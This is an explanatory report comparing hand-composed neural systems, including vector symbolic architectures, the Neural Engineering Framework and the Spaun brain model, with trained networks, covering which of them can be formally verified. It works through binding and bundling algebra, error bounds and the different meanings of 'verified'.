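# Hand-composed neural systems and trained networks: which can be verified, and what it costs in capability

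## What is being compared, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next. A layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f turns the vector x into f(Ax + b). The transformer, the design used in today's language models, adds attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text.

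A neural network's weights usually come from training. An algorithm starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody assigns a function to any particular neuron in a trained network. In a hand-composed system, people choose the weights themselves or derive them from a program, so they know in advance what each part does. The two kinds of system differ in what they can do and in what anyone can prove about them.

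*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the difference with two small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first uses only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and a line of algebra shows that it outputs max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs for every pair of real numbers. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so a tester might think it approximates the maximum. But for (100, 0) it outputs 107.9 instead of 100.

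### From hand-composed to trained

Most real systems fall between the extremes. Of these, Spaun (the Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) is nearest the hand-composed end. Chris Eliasmith's group built this brain model from modules of spiking neurons and gave each module a job. In *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) list Spaun among the cognitive architectures that use vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), which represent symbols as long vectors. They also describe a purer and much smaller hand-composed system, a robot controller whose designers wrote every rule linking a sensor reading to an action as a vector, then added the vectors together.

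People can also write a program and have a tool turn it into weights. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, does this for programs in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. Language models can now do similar work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. Two models then separately translated the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

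Sketchpad (Mohsenvand, 2026) is a system for long arithmetic that combines a hand-designed structure with a trained part. Ordinary code lays out a sum on a sheet of cells. A small trained vision-language model receives three cells at a time and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. The code writes these down and moves on, but never computes a digit of the result itself.

In other systems, all the weights come from data, but people restrict the form they can take. The example in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) is Transformer Programs, a method that constrains both the model and its training so that the trained network can be converted into a discrete program. The systems furthest from hand-composed ones are large language models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which are trained end to end. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out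 that developers of such systems need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A system's place on this scale does not by itself decide what people can prove about it. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained attention layers to chain family relations ("is X an ancestor of Y?") from yes-or-no answers alone. Finite checks on the weights then proved that all 23 layers that learned the task are correct for inputs of every size, provided that the relations contain no cycles and the accompanying language model has read the sentences correctly. Although the weights were learned from data, the proof was possible because the design forced each layer into the form of a finite table.

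### What counts as a proof

Verification needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification, and a proof that covers every allowed input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form:

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

Here f is the function the network computes, X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is the property the output must have. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) does not have property ψ. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

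The model f is an idealisation, and the chip may compute something slightly different. Somani (2026) states in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* that the proofs apply to an exact-arithmetic version of the network, not to the rounded arithmetic of the running software. Lower precision can turn a clearly right answer into a clearly wrong one. When Mohsenvand compressed a preliminary version of the Sketchpad model to 4-bit numbers, the lead of the correct output over its nearest rival went from +9.4 to −8.9 in some cases. The final check therefore ran on the laptop and browser that would run the model.

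Writing down the property ψ is often harder than proving it. Bollig remarks that anyone who could state precisely when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. People can write down narrower properties, for instance that a network sorts a list, or that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes. A proof also holds only for inputs in the set X. Somani's largest verified circuit, which picks the right closing quotation mark, has a proof that covers only 1,280 listed prompts. *The Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes formal verification as a full guarantee under stated assumptions.

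Testing gives much weaker assurance. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, and admits entries based on their results on 10,000 random sums and ten awkward ones. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that a five-parameter entry designed by an AI agent got all 10,010 right. Getting 10,000 random sums right supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, so the design could still be wrong on up to about 3 × 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁰ possible pairs. It may well be exact, but the test cannot establish that.

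Such hidden errors occur in practice. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to recognise correct binary sums, with 150 models for each of three number lengths. All the models passed extensive checks, but one of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made mistakes on sums held back until after those checks. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models erred on the same input, and a tester would need to draw about three million held-back cases at random for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

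They also prove a general result about threshold circuits, which are networks of units that switch on when a weighted sum passes a set level. For any function that such a circuit computes with at least two layers, exponentially many other circuits, allowed one more unit, match the function everywhere except on a block of inputs. These blocks don't overlap, so a single example can rule out at most one of the other circuits. Certifying the function from examples alone therefore takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the input. This limit applies to judging a network by its outputs, and someone who can inspect the weights has more information.

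### Circuits, superposition and faithfulness

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability inspect a trained network's weights to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. The resulting explanation may be illuminating, and even correct, without proving anything about untested inputs.

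Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. To isolate one, Somani keeps a chosen set of connections and sets the contribution of all others to zero. The circuit is faithful if it reproduces what the full network does. Somani's formal version requires the circuit C and the full model M to reach the same decision d on every input in a declared set D:

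∀x ∈ D: d(C, x) = d(M, x)

Researchers more often estimate faithfulness on examples, by removing parts and watching what changes. A circuit can do its task perfectly and still work differently from the original network. In Somani's quotation-mark circuit, for example, the attention component is a short program that Somani installed in place of the trained one.

Finding the parts is hard partly because of superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons, in overlapping directions. A space of N dimensions has room for only N exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A trained network can give each feature one of these directions, so that any single neuron takes part in many features and has no clean job of its own. VSA designers exploit the same geometry on purpose, as Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures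 as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware*, explain. The difference is that the designers keep a list of their vectors, and nobody has such a list for a trained network. (VSA papers also use "superposition" for the deliberate adding of vectors. The other name for that operation, bundling, avoids the clash.)

### Four claims about one adder

People use "verified" for at least four different claims about a neural network. A network N that adds one column of digits can illustrate how they differ. It takes two digits a and b and a carry c, and outputs a digit and a new carry.

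*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) names robustness as the property that verification research has studied most. Suppose N receives pictures of digits, and x₀ is one particular picture of a 5 above a 6. The claim is that no small change to the picture alters the output:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

This formula doesn't mention addition, so a network that outputs 7 for every picture satisfies it. Some versions replace N(x₀) with the correct answer, which constrains the output for one sum and its near copies but not for any other sum. Even this modest property takes a lot of computation to prove. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge.

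A much stronger claim is that the network equals a given program:

∀a, b ∈ {0, …, 9}, ∀c ∈ {0, 1}: N(a, b, c) = ((a + b + c) mod 10, ⌊(a + b + c)/10⌋)

There are only 200 cases, so anyone can run them all, and exhaustive testing is a proof here. Sketchpad's table for addition has 242 entries, because cells can also be blank. Mohsenvand extends the result to numbers of any length by induction. The first column of any sum is an entry in the table, so the model gets its digit and carry right. With the correct carry, the second column is also an entry in the table, so the model gets that right too, and so on to the last column. Checking the 2,446 entries for all of Sketchpad's operations takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

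The argument depends on the surrounding code presenting the right cells, which Mohsenvand's machine-checked proof does not cover. It also depends on each step receiving only its own cells. If a step can draw on earlier steps, as in a language model's chain of thought, no finite set of tests is enough in general. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no such restriction, solved 217 of 220 long sums and products, and its three wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

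An accuracy claim concerns an average. For a network that adds whole ten-digit numbers, it might read:

Pr[N(a, b) = a + b] ≥ 0.99, for a and b drawn uniformly at random

This allows 10¹⁸ wrong sums, and they need not be spread evenly. Fewer than one random pair in a billion produces a carry that starts in the units column and continues through all the others, so a network could fail on every such pair with almost no effect on its average accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of this kind for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. They turn an explanation of the network into a proof by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, and a proof far shorter than trying every input guaranteed 95.31%. They also found that more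 faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Claims about harm are of another order. Suppose a hospital pump uses the adder to total a patient's doses, and the harm to rule out is a daily total above some limit L:

∀w ∈ W, ∀ days t: dose(N, w, t) ≤ L

W now has to describe the world, including how nurses enter numbers, how the pump responds, and what happens when a sensor fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this a world model and require it alongside a safety specification and a verifier. They also accept a bound on the probability of harm in place of a guarantee that harm never occurs. A perfect adder does not guarantee the claim, since a nurse may type in the wrong dose, and it is not strictly necessary if a separate valve caps the flow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods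 cannot deliver strong assurance of this sort for frontier AI systems.

A network that equals a program on a set of inputs has perfect accuracy on those inputs, however often each one occurs. Otherwise, proving one claim establishes little about the others, so saying that someone has "verified" a network means little without specifying which claim they proved.

### The case for each side

The argument for hand-composed systems is that engineers can prove known parts correct one at a time and then reason about how they fit together. Kleyko and colleagues liken building a vector symbolic architecture (VSA) structure from known vectors to conventional computing, and contrast it with the hidden layers of modern networks, whose activity people often cannot easily interpret. Mohsenvand gives a small theorem showing that if a calculation chains together verified procedures, a wrong answer can come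 only from a procedure that computes the wrong function, an input copied wrongly from one step to the next, or a mistake in the program that combines the results. An engineer can check for each of these separately, but nobody can yet list the parts of a large language model in order to check it this way.

The argument for working on trained networks is that they have the capability, so they are what needs assurance. Addition is an easy case for hand composition because people already know the program, but recognizing handwriting is harder. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a digit classifier without seeing any images, and its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%, and training a network of the same shape scored 97%. Where no one can write the program, a proof about a hand-composed substitute does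 not apply to the trained network people use. However, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that current methods for proving properties of trained networks work only on small models.

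## How is a neural system composed from vectors that stand for symbols?

The designer of a vector symbolic architecture starts with a list of symbols and draws a random vector for each one. In Kleyko and colleagues' examples, a vector has N components, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each vector only has to differ from the others on the list, so nothing in the vector for DOG describes dogs. When N is large, vectors drawn at random will almost certainly differ.

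Designers measure how similar two vectors are with the dot product, which multiplies matching components and adds up the results. The dot product of a vector with itself is N. For two independent random vectors, it averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about √N, which is a small fraction of N once N is in the thousands. Vectors of real numbers behave the same way. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, note that the angle between two random real vectors with 10,000 components is almost certainly between 85 and 95 degrees.

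### A record in eight numbers

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, give the example of a record that describes a small dog. It has two roles, SIZE and SPECIES, and two fillers, SMALL and DOG. Eight components are far too few for practical use (Kleyko and colleagues suggest more than 1,000), but they fit on a line:

- SIZE = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1)
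- SMALL = (−1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1)
- SPECIES = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1)
- DOG = (+1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1)

The simplest way to describe the dog would be to add the vectors SMALL and DOG. This is called bundling, and the sum resembles both vectors. But the sum can be ambiguous when it describes two things. Plate (1995) points out in *Holographic Reduced Representations* that the vectors for a red circle and a blue triangle have the same sum as those for a red triangle and a blue circle.

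So the designer first joins each filler to its role. This is binding, and in this scheme it means multiplying component by component:

- SIZE ⊙ SMALL = (−1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1)
- SPECIES ⊙ DOG = (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1)

A bound pair resembles neither of its parts. Out of a possible 8, the first pair has a similarity of 2 with SIZE and 0 with SMALL. Adding the two pairs gives the record:

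R = (0, −2, +2, 0, +2, 0, 0, +2)

To look up the animal's size, multiply R by SIZE. Every component of SIZE squares to 1, so SIZE ⊙ SIZE ⊙ SMALL is just SMALL. The other pair doesn't simplify:

SIZE ⊙ R = SMALL + (SIZE ⊙ SPECIES ⊙ DOG)

The product in brackets works out as (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1), and adding it to SMALL gives

SIZE ⊙ R = (0, +2, +2, 0, −2, 0, 0, −2)

This step is unbinding, and the second vector in the sum is noise. It has cancelled four of SMALL's components and doubled the other four. To get rid of it, the system needs a clean-up memory, a stored list of known vectors. Suppose the list also holds two symbols that the record doesn't contain:

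- LARGE = (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1)
- CAT = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

The noisy vector has a similarity of 8 with SMALL, 4 with CAT, and 0 with both LARGE and DOG. Clean-up picks the symbol with the highest similarity and returns the exact vector for SMALL. CAT scored 4 by chance, and with so few components, a different random choice of vectors could easily have given a wrong symbol the highest score. With 1,000 components, the right symbol would score about 1,000 and a wrong one would typically score within about 45 of zero. The next section covers how many pairs a record can hold before clean-up starts to fail.

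This scheme can also solve analogies, because multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing. Schlegel and colleagues work through the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?", which comes from Pentti Kanerva. One record binds the roles NAME, CURRENCY and CAPITAL to USA, DOLLAR and WASHINGTON, and another binds the same roles to MEXICO, PESO and MEXICO CITY. Multiplying the records together gives nine terms. In three of them the roles match and cancel, which leaves USA ⊙ MEXICO, DOLLAR ⊙ PESO and WASHINGTON ⊙ MEXICO CITY. Multiplying everything by DOLLAR then turns DOLLAR ⊙ PESO into PESO and leaves the other eight terms as noise. Clean-up finds PESO without the system ever looking up which role the dollar fills.

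The same cancellation causes a problem if a designer tries to mark the second place in a list by binding a position vector to itself, because the result is a vector of ones. Kleyko and colleagues instead shuffle the components, applying one fixed shuffle once for the first place, twice for the second, and so on.

Unbinding also requires knowing one of the two factors. If a system has only the product a ⊙ b ⊙ c, and each factor could be any of 100 symbols, there are a million combinations to try. Kleyko and colleagues describe a faster method called a resonator network. It keeps an estimate of each factor, uses the estimates of two of them to unbind the third, cleans up the result, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

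### Tensor products: exact but large

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, had earlier proposed a binding operation that can avoid the noise altogether. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every component of the filler f multiplied by every component of the role r. In a network, each entry is the activity of one unit. A structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

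s = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Smolensky proved that every filler can be recovered exactly if each role has at most one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The proof is short. For linearly independent roles, there is always an unbinding vector uᵢ whose dot product is 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the structure by it gives

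s · uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

and every other filler drops out. The small-dog record shows this in its simplest form, since SIZE and SPECIES happen to have a dot product of exactly 0. Multiplying SMALL ⊗ SIZE + DOG ⊗ SPECIES by SIZE gives 8 times SMALL plus 0 times DOG, with no noise and no need for clean-up.

If the roles overlap and the system unbinds with the role vector itself instead of computing uᵢ, other fillers leak in. Relative to the correct filler, the strength of filler j is

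(‖rⱼ‖ / ‖rᵢ‖) cos θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two roles. For two roles of equal length at 60 degrees, the wrong filler comes through at half strength.

Exactness requires more space. The record now takes 64 numbers instead of 8, and n linearly independent roles need at least n role units. Plate notes that the size grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. With 1,000-component vectors, a bound pair takes a million numbers, and binding that pair to a further role takes a billion.

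The guarantee also covers only one structure at a time. If a network holds the strings *ab* and *cd* together, with roles for first and second position, the sum is the same as for *ad* and *cb*. Smolensky's remedy is to use different roles, such as "comes just before *b*", to keep the pairs separate, but the designer has to choose those roles because the theorem doesn't specify them.

### Circular convolution: a fixed size and some noise

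Plate wanted a bound pair to be the same size as its parts, so that it could itself become a part of something larger. His holographic reduced representations use vectors of real numbers and bind them by circular convolution:

cⱼ = Σₖ aₖ x₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎

Here the subscript j − k wraps around, so that −1 means the last component. With three components,

- c₀ = a₀x₀ + a₂x₁ + a₁x₂
- c₁ = a₁x₀ + a₀x₁ + a₂x₂
- c₂ = a₂x₀ + a₁x₁ + a₀x₂

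All nine entries of the tensor product go in, and three numbers come out. (Component-by-component multiplication discards more: it keeps only the diagonal of the table, a₀x₀, a₁x₁ and a₂x₂.)

To recover x, Plate convolves c with a rearranged copy of a, written a*, which keeps the first component in place and reverses the order of the rest. The first component of the result is

x₀(a₀² + a₁² + a₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)(a₀a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₂a₀)

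If the designer draws the components independently with mean 0 and variance 1/N, the first bracket averages 1 and the second averages 0. The answer is therefore x₀ plus noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This makes the answer slightly wrong even for a single pair, whereas ±1 vectors give an exact answer in that case.

Losing some detail lets designers nest structures without making the vectors longer. Plate encodes "Mark ate the fish" as a sum of role–filler pairs, then uses the whole vector as a filler in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", which fits in a vector of the same length. Because detail is lost, the system needs a clean-up memory that stores every item it might output.

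Plate describes two further problems. Convolution gives the same result in either order, so if a sentence about eating contains another sentence about eating, the system can confuse the agent of the object with the object of the agent. In a stack, where the newest item sits on top, each cycle of adding and removing an item slightly corrupts everything underneath. Plate addresses the first problem with versions of convolution in which order matters, and the second with special vectors that have an exact inverse.

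The table compares the resources required for vectors of N components. The step counts in the last two rows come from Schlegel and colleagues.

| Binding operation | Size of a bound pair | Recovery from one pair | Recovery from several pairs | Steps to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | N², then N³ at the next level | Exact | Exact if the roles are linearly independent | N² |
| Circular convolution | N | Approximate | Approximate, more noise per pair | About N log N |
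| Multiplication of ±1 vectors | N | Exact | Approximate, more noise per pair | About N |

Chris Eliasmith's group builds on Plate's version, which binds vectors by circular convolution (⊛). Binding a vector to itself this way gives a new vector instead of a row of ones, so Joffe and Eliasmith can number the places in a list ONE, ONE ⊛ ONE, ONE ⊛ ONE ⊛ ONE and so on.

### Solving for the weights

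So far this is only algebra, which any computer can do without neurons. The Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), which Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published in 2003, turns the algebra into a neural network. Stewart (2012), in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*, calls it a neural compiler. The designer specifies the neurons, the values they should represent and the functions to compute, and the NEF solves for the connection weights. The framework rests on three principles.

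**Representation.** A group of neurons stands for a vector x. Dumont, Stöckel and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically-Based Computation*, give the firing rate of neuron i as

aᵢ(x) = G[αᵢ⟨eᵢ, x⟩ + βᵢ]

The vector eᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, and ⟨eᵢ, x⟩ is its dot product with x. The gain αᵢ scales this product, the bias βᵢ shifts it, and G converts the resulting input current into the firing rate aᵢ(x). The designer draws the directions, gains and biases at random, within ranges that suit the brain area being modelled. Each neuron also has a decoding vector dᵢ, and the linear sum Σᵢ aᵢ(x)dᵢ approximates x.

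**Transformation.** The same firing rates can yield a function of x. The designer picks sample values of x and finds the decoding vectors that minimise

Σₓ ‖f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x)dᵢ‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to points, and it has a direct solution. The weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next group is then

wⱼᵢ = αⱼ⟨eⱼ, dᵢ⟩

To build a network that binds, the designer sets f to circular convolution. A Fourier transform turns convolution into component-by-component multiplication, so the neurons only have to multiply pairs of numbers, with fixed linear maps before and after.

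Connections from a group of neurons back to itself let the value it represents follow a chosen differential equation. A synapse smooths its input, so with time constant τ and total input v, the represented value x obeys τ dx/dt = −x + v. To get dx/dt = g(x) + u, where u is an outside signal, the designer sets v = x + τ(g(x) + u). The looping connections must then compute x + τg(x), which least squares can again fit. If g is zero, the group holds its value after the outside signal stops, as a working memory must.

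In each of these steps the designer fits weights to a function already written down, rather than training the network to recall lists of digits by correcting its errors. Dumont and colleagues contrast this approach with end-to-end training. They divide a task into parts, fit a network to each part, and join the networks. Each part is easier to fit than the whole, but the division reflects the designer's theory of the task, so a poor theory produces a poor model. Dumont and colleagues add that the designer can still train the joined network as a whole afterwards.

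Every group of neurons in such a system comes with a specification, the function f, which helps anyone hoping to prove things about the system. However, the weights only approximate f, and the running network sends spikes instead of smooth firing rates, so a theorem about exact convolution applies to the neurons only up to an error that someone has to bound separately. Dumont and colleagues explain that the number of directions a group of neurons must cover to approximate f grows exponentially with the dimension of x, unless the values of x have some special structure.

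### Compression and action selection

The semantic pointer architecture (SPA) is Eliasmith's proposal for arranging such networks into a model of the whole brain. In *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*, Stewart and Eliasmith (2014) present it as a hypothesis about how the mammalian brain is organised. They use the NEF to build the model and a program called Nengo to simulate it. The SPA adds two ideas to binding and bundling.

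The first is compression. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012), which introduced Spaun to a wide audience, describes a semantic pointer as an element of a compressed vector space. A chain of layers reduces an image, which is a long list of pixel values, to a shorter vector that later parts can handle more easily. Conversely, to produce movement, the system expands a short command into detailed signals for the arm. Binding a list of items into one vector is also compression.

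The architecture must also choose which operation happens next, and Eliasmith uses a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to do this. It computes a utility for each available action from the system's current state, selects the action with the highest utility, and opens or closes the routes between the other parts accordingly. A conventional program would do this with "if" statements. The same memory and arm controller can serve every task because only the routing changes.

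### Spaun remembers a list

Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons and, by Stewart and Eliasmith's count, 60 billion connections. Its only input is a sequence of 28-by-28-pixel images of characters, each shown for 150 milliseconds and followed by a blank of the same length. Its only output is the movement of a simulated arm, which has mass and inertia and draws the answers. Between input and output are the compression stages for vision, memory and movement, the action selector, and five subsystems. The subsystems turn visual patterns into concepts, extract relations between items, evaluate rewards, unpack memories, and control the timing of movements.

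In the serial memory task, the model receives a list of digits and has to write it out. For the list 4, 7, 2, the run goes as follows.

1. The images "A" and "3" identify the task. The basal ganglia switch the model into its storage state.
2. The image of the 4 arrives. The visual layers compress its 784 pixels into a shorter pattern of visual features, and another network maps this pattern to the concept vector FOUR.
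3. The model binds FOUR to a vector for the first position, P1, and adds the result to working memory.
4. The same steps follow for the 7 and the 2. The memory now holds M = FOUR ⊛ P1 + SEVEN ⊛ P2 + TWO ⊛ P3.
5. A question mark appears, and the basal ganglia reroute the connections for recall.
6. The model unbinds P1 from M, which gives FOUR plus noise. It maps this to a known movement command, expands the command into torques at the joints, and draws a 4.
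7. It does the same for P2 and P3.

While Spaun runs, researchers can decode the spikes in its memory area into a vector and compare it with the designers' list of vectors for every concept in Spaun's vocabulary. This shows what the memory contains at each moment. Spaun itself does not use this readout.

Spaun's recall of lists is imperfect, as Eliasmith's group intended. They ran 40 instances of the model for each list length, each with newly drawn neuron parameters, and compared the results with human recall. Like people, the model remembered items at the start and end of a list better than those in the middle. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. Spaun therefore succeeds as a theory of human memory, but it would fail verification against its own task description, which requires it to reproduce a list of any length.

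### Results on the eight tasks

The model performs all eight tasks without any changes in between, and in any order. The results come from Eliasmith's 2012 paper.

| Task | What Spaun has to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Redraw a handwritten digit in the same style | Copies keep the style of the original |
| Image recognition | Write the digit shown in its own default style | 94% correct on new digits from the MNIST collection; people score about 98% |
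| Reinforcement learning | Find the best-paying of three options as the odds change | Learns to follow the changing rewards |
| Serial memory | Write out a list | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's intervals |
| Counting | Count on from a given number | Reproduces human reaction times and the way their spread grows |
| Question answering | Say what is at a position in a list, or where an item is | Yields a new prediction about human behaviour |
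| Rapid variable creation | Complete a pattern such as 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 from examples | The first neural architecture to solve the task |
| Fluid reasoning | Complete a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% after adjustment; people score 89% |

The last task imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of figures. Joffe and Eliasmith describe how an earlier SPA model solved such problems. The model unbinds the vector for each cell from the vector for the next cell to get a vector for the change between them. It averages these changes into a single rule and applies the rule to the last known cell. This "learning" consists entirely of vector arithmetic and changes no weights.

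People scored 89% on the five matrices, out of 36, that involve only induction, where guessing would score 13%. Spaun's 88% is a "match-adjusted" rate, rather than a raw score, on equivalent problems made of digits. The near-tie is good evidence that one simple rule-finding method reaches human accuracy on this kind of problem, but it is little evidence about the other 31 matrices.

Several rows of the table show how closely Spaun resembles people, not how often it answers correctly. The group was trying to explain how a brain coordinates many tasks with the same parts, and Eliasmith says that no single task is the point. The paper also acknowledges that Spaun can't learn a completely new task or move its gaze, and that its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9.

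### Which parts came from data

Spaun's designers set only part of it by hand. They chose the subsystems, the routes between them, the actions and the way memory encodes a list. They drew the neuron parameters at random and took four time constants from measurements of neurotransmitters. They found most of the connection weights by optimising against functions they had specified, as the NEF prescribes. Eliasmith notes that a biologically plausible learning rule could find these weights too, but more slowly.

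The visual system is different, because nobody can write down the function from pixels to digits. *How to Train Spaun's Visual System* (Hunsberger, 2015), a tutorial from the same group, explains how to train it using autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a hidden layer, and restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn a statistical model of the training images. Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units in either type of network. The first stage of Spaun is therefore a trained network, and the 94% score on MNIST is for that stage.

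In the reinforcement learning task, rewards also change the connection weights between the cortex and the basal ganglia while the model runs. Eliasmith reports, based on simulations rather than a proof, that these changes do not harm the other seven tasks.

The division affects what can be proved. Given the right concept vectors, the storage and recall of a list follow from known algebra, plus approximation error. But whether a handwritten digit produces the vector for FOUR or for NINE depends on learned weights, which the algebra does not describe.

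### Spaun 2.0

*Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) presents an early version of the model, with 2.3 million neurons and six tasks. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a reorganised and rebuilt version of the eight-task model, with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. The rebuilt version is more accurate than the original on the memory task and both pattern-completion tasks.

Choo then added three abilities. The arm controller can adapt to unknown forces that push on the arm, the visual system accepts full-colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the model can follow general instructions, whereas in the original the designers had to build in the procedure for each task. Choo presents the additions as evidence that models built with the SPA and the NEF can support complex extensions. This partly supports the main advantage claimed for composition, that people can replace a part without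 redesigning the whole, although Choo had to reorganise the model first.

In the summary of a talk titled *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith says the new visual system sorts images into more than 1,000 categories. Each colour image has 196,608 input values, compared with 784 for images in the original model. Memory and action selection still work on vectors the designers chose, but far more of what the model can recognise now depends on the part they had to fit to data.

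## What can be proved about a vector symbolic system, and does it hold on real inputs?

If the designers of a memory draw its vectors at random, they can calculate in advance how often it will return the wrong symbol. They can use the same short calculation to find how long the vectors need to be.

### The chance of misreading a bundle

A vector symbolic system adds K random vectors, each with D components of +1 or −1, to make a bundle V. To find out which vectors V contains, the system takes the dot product of V with every vector on its list and picks the K vectors with the highest scores. The result is wrong if any vector outside the bundle outscores one inside it.

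Let A be a vector in the bundle and R a vector outside it. Since V is A plus K − 1 others,

A · V = D + (the sum of K − 1 random dot products)

R · V = (the sum of K random dot products)

The dot product of two random vectors averages 0 and has a variance of D. A's lead over R therefore averages D, with variance (K − 1)D + KD = (2K − 1)D. The lead is the sum of D independent contributions, one per component, so for large D it nearly follows a normal distribution. For R to overtake A, the lead has to fall below its average by

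z = D / √((2K − 1)D) = √(D / (2K − 1))

standard deviations.

Suppose a bundle holds 20 vectors of 900 components, and the list contains 1,000 others. Then z = √(900/39) = 4.8, and the chance that a given outsider beats a given member is about 1 in 1.3 million. There are 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such comparisons, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most about 1.6%. (The comparisons share vectors and so aren't independent, but the sum of their probabilities is still an upper limit.)

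Gallant and Okaywe (2013) derived this formula in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* and compared it with simulations and with an earlier bound by Plate. Their figures for the formula and the simulations allow a risk of up to 2%, while those for Plate's bound allow 1%.

| Vectors in the bundle | Other vectors on the list | Components needed (formula) | Components needed (simulation) | Components needed (Plate's bound) |
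|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 899 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6,927 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | Not simulated | 148,000 |

The required vector length grows slightly faster than the number of vectors in the bundle, but only slowly with the size of the list. A system that tolerates mistakes can use much shorter vectors. In the simulations of the smallest system, 350 components were enough for 18 of the 20 highest scores to belong to members.

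The same formula shows how many role–filler pairs a record can hold, since unbinding a role from a record of K pairs gives the right filler plus K − 1 noise vectors. With 1,000-component vectors and 1,000 symbols, a lookup returns the wrong filler at most 0.7% of the time in a record of 27 pairs, and at most 19% of the time in a record of 40.

These numbers come from far out in the tail of a normal approximation, where it is least reliable. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of random signs for every D, guarantees only that the risk in the 900-component example is below 16%. Guaranteeing a risk below 2% takes 1,057 components, about a sixth more than the estimate.

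### What the theorems assume

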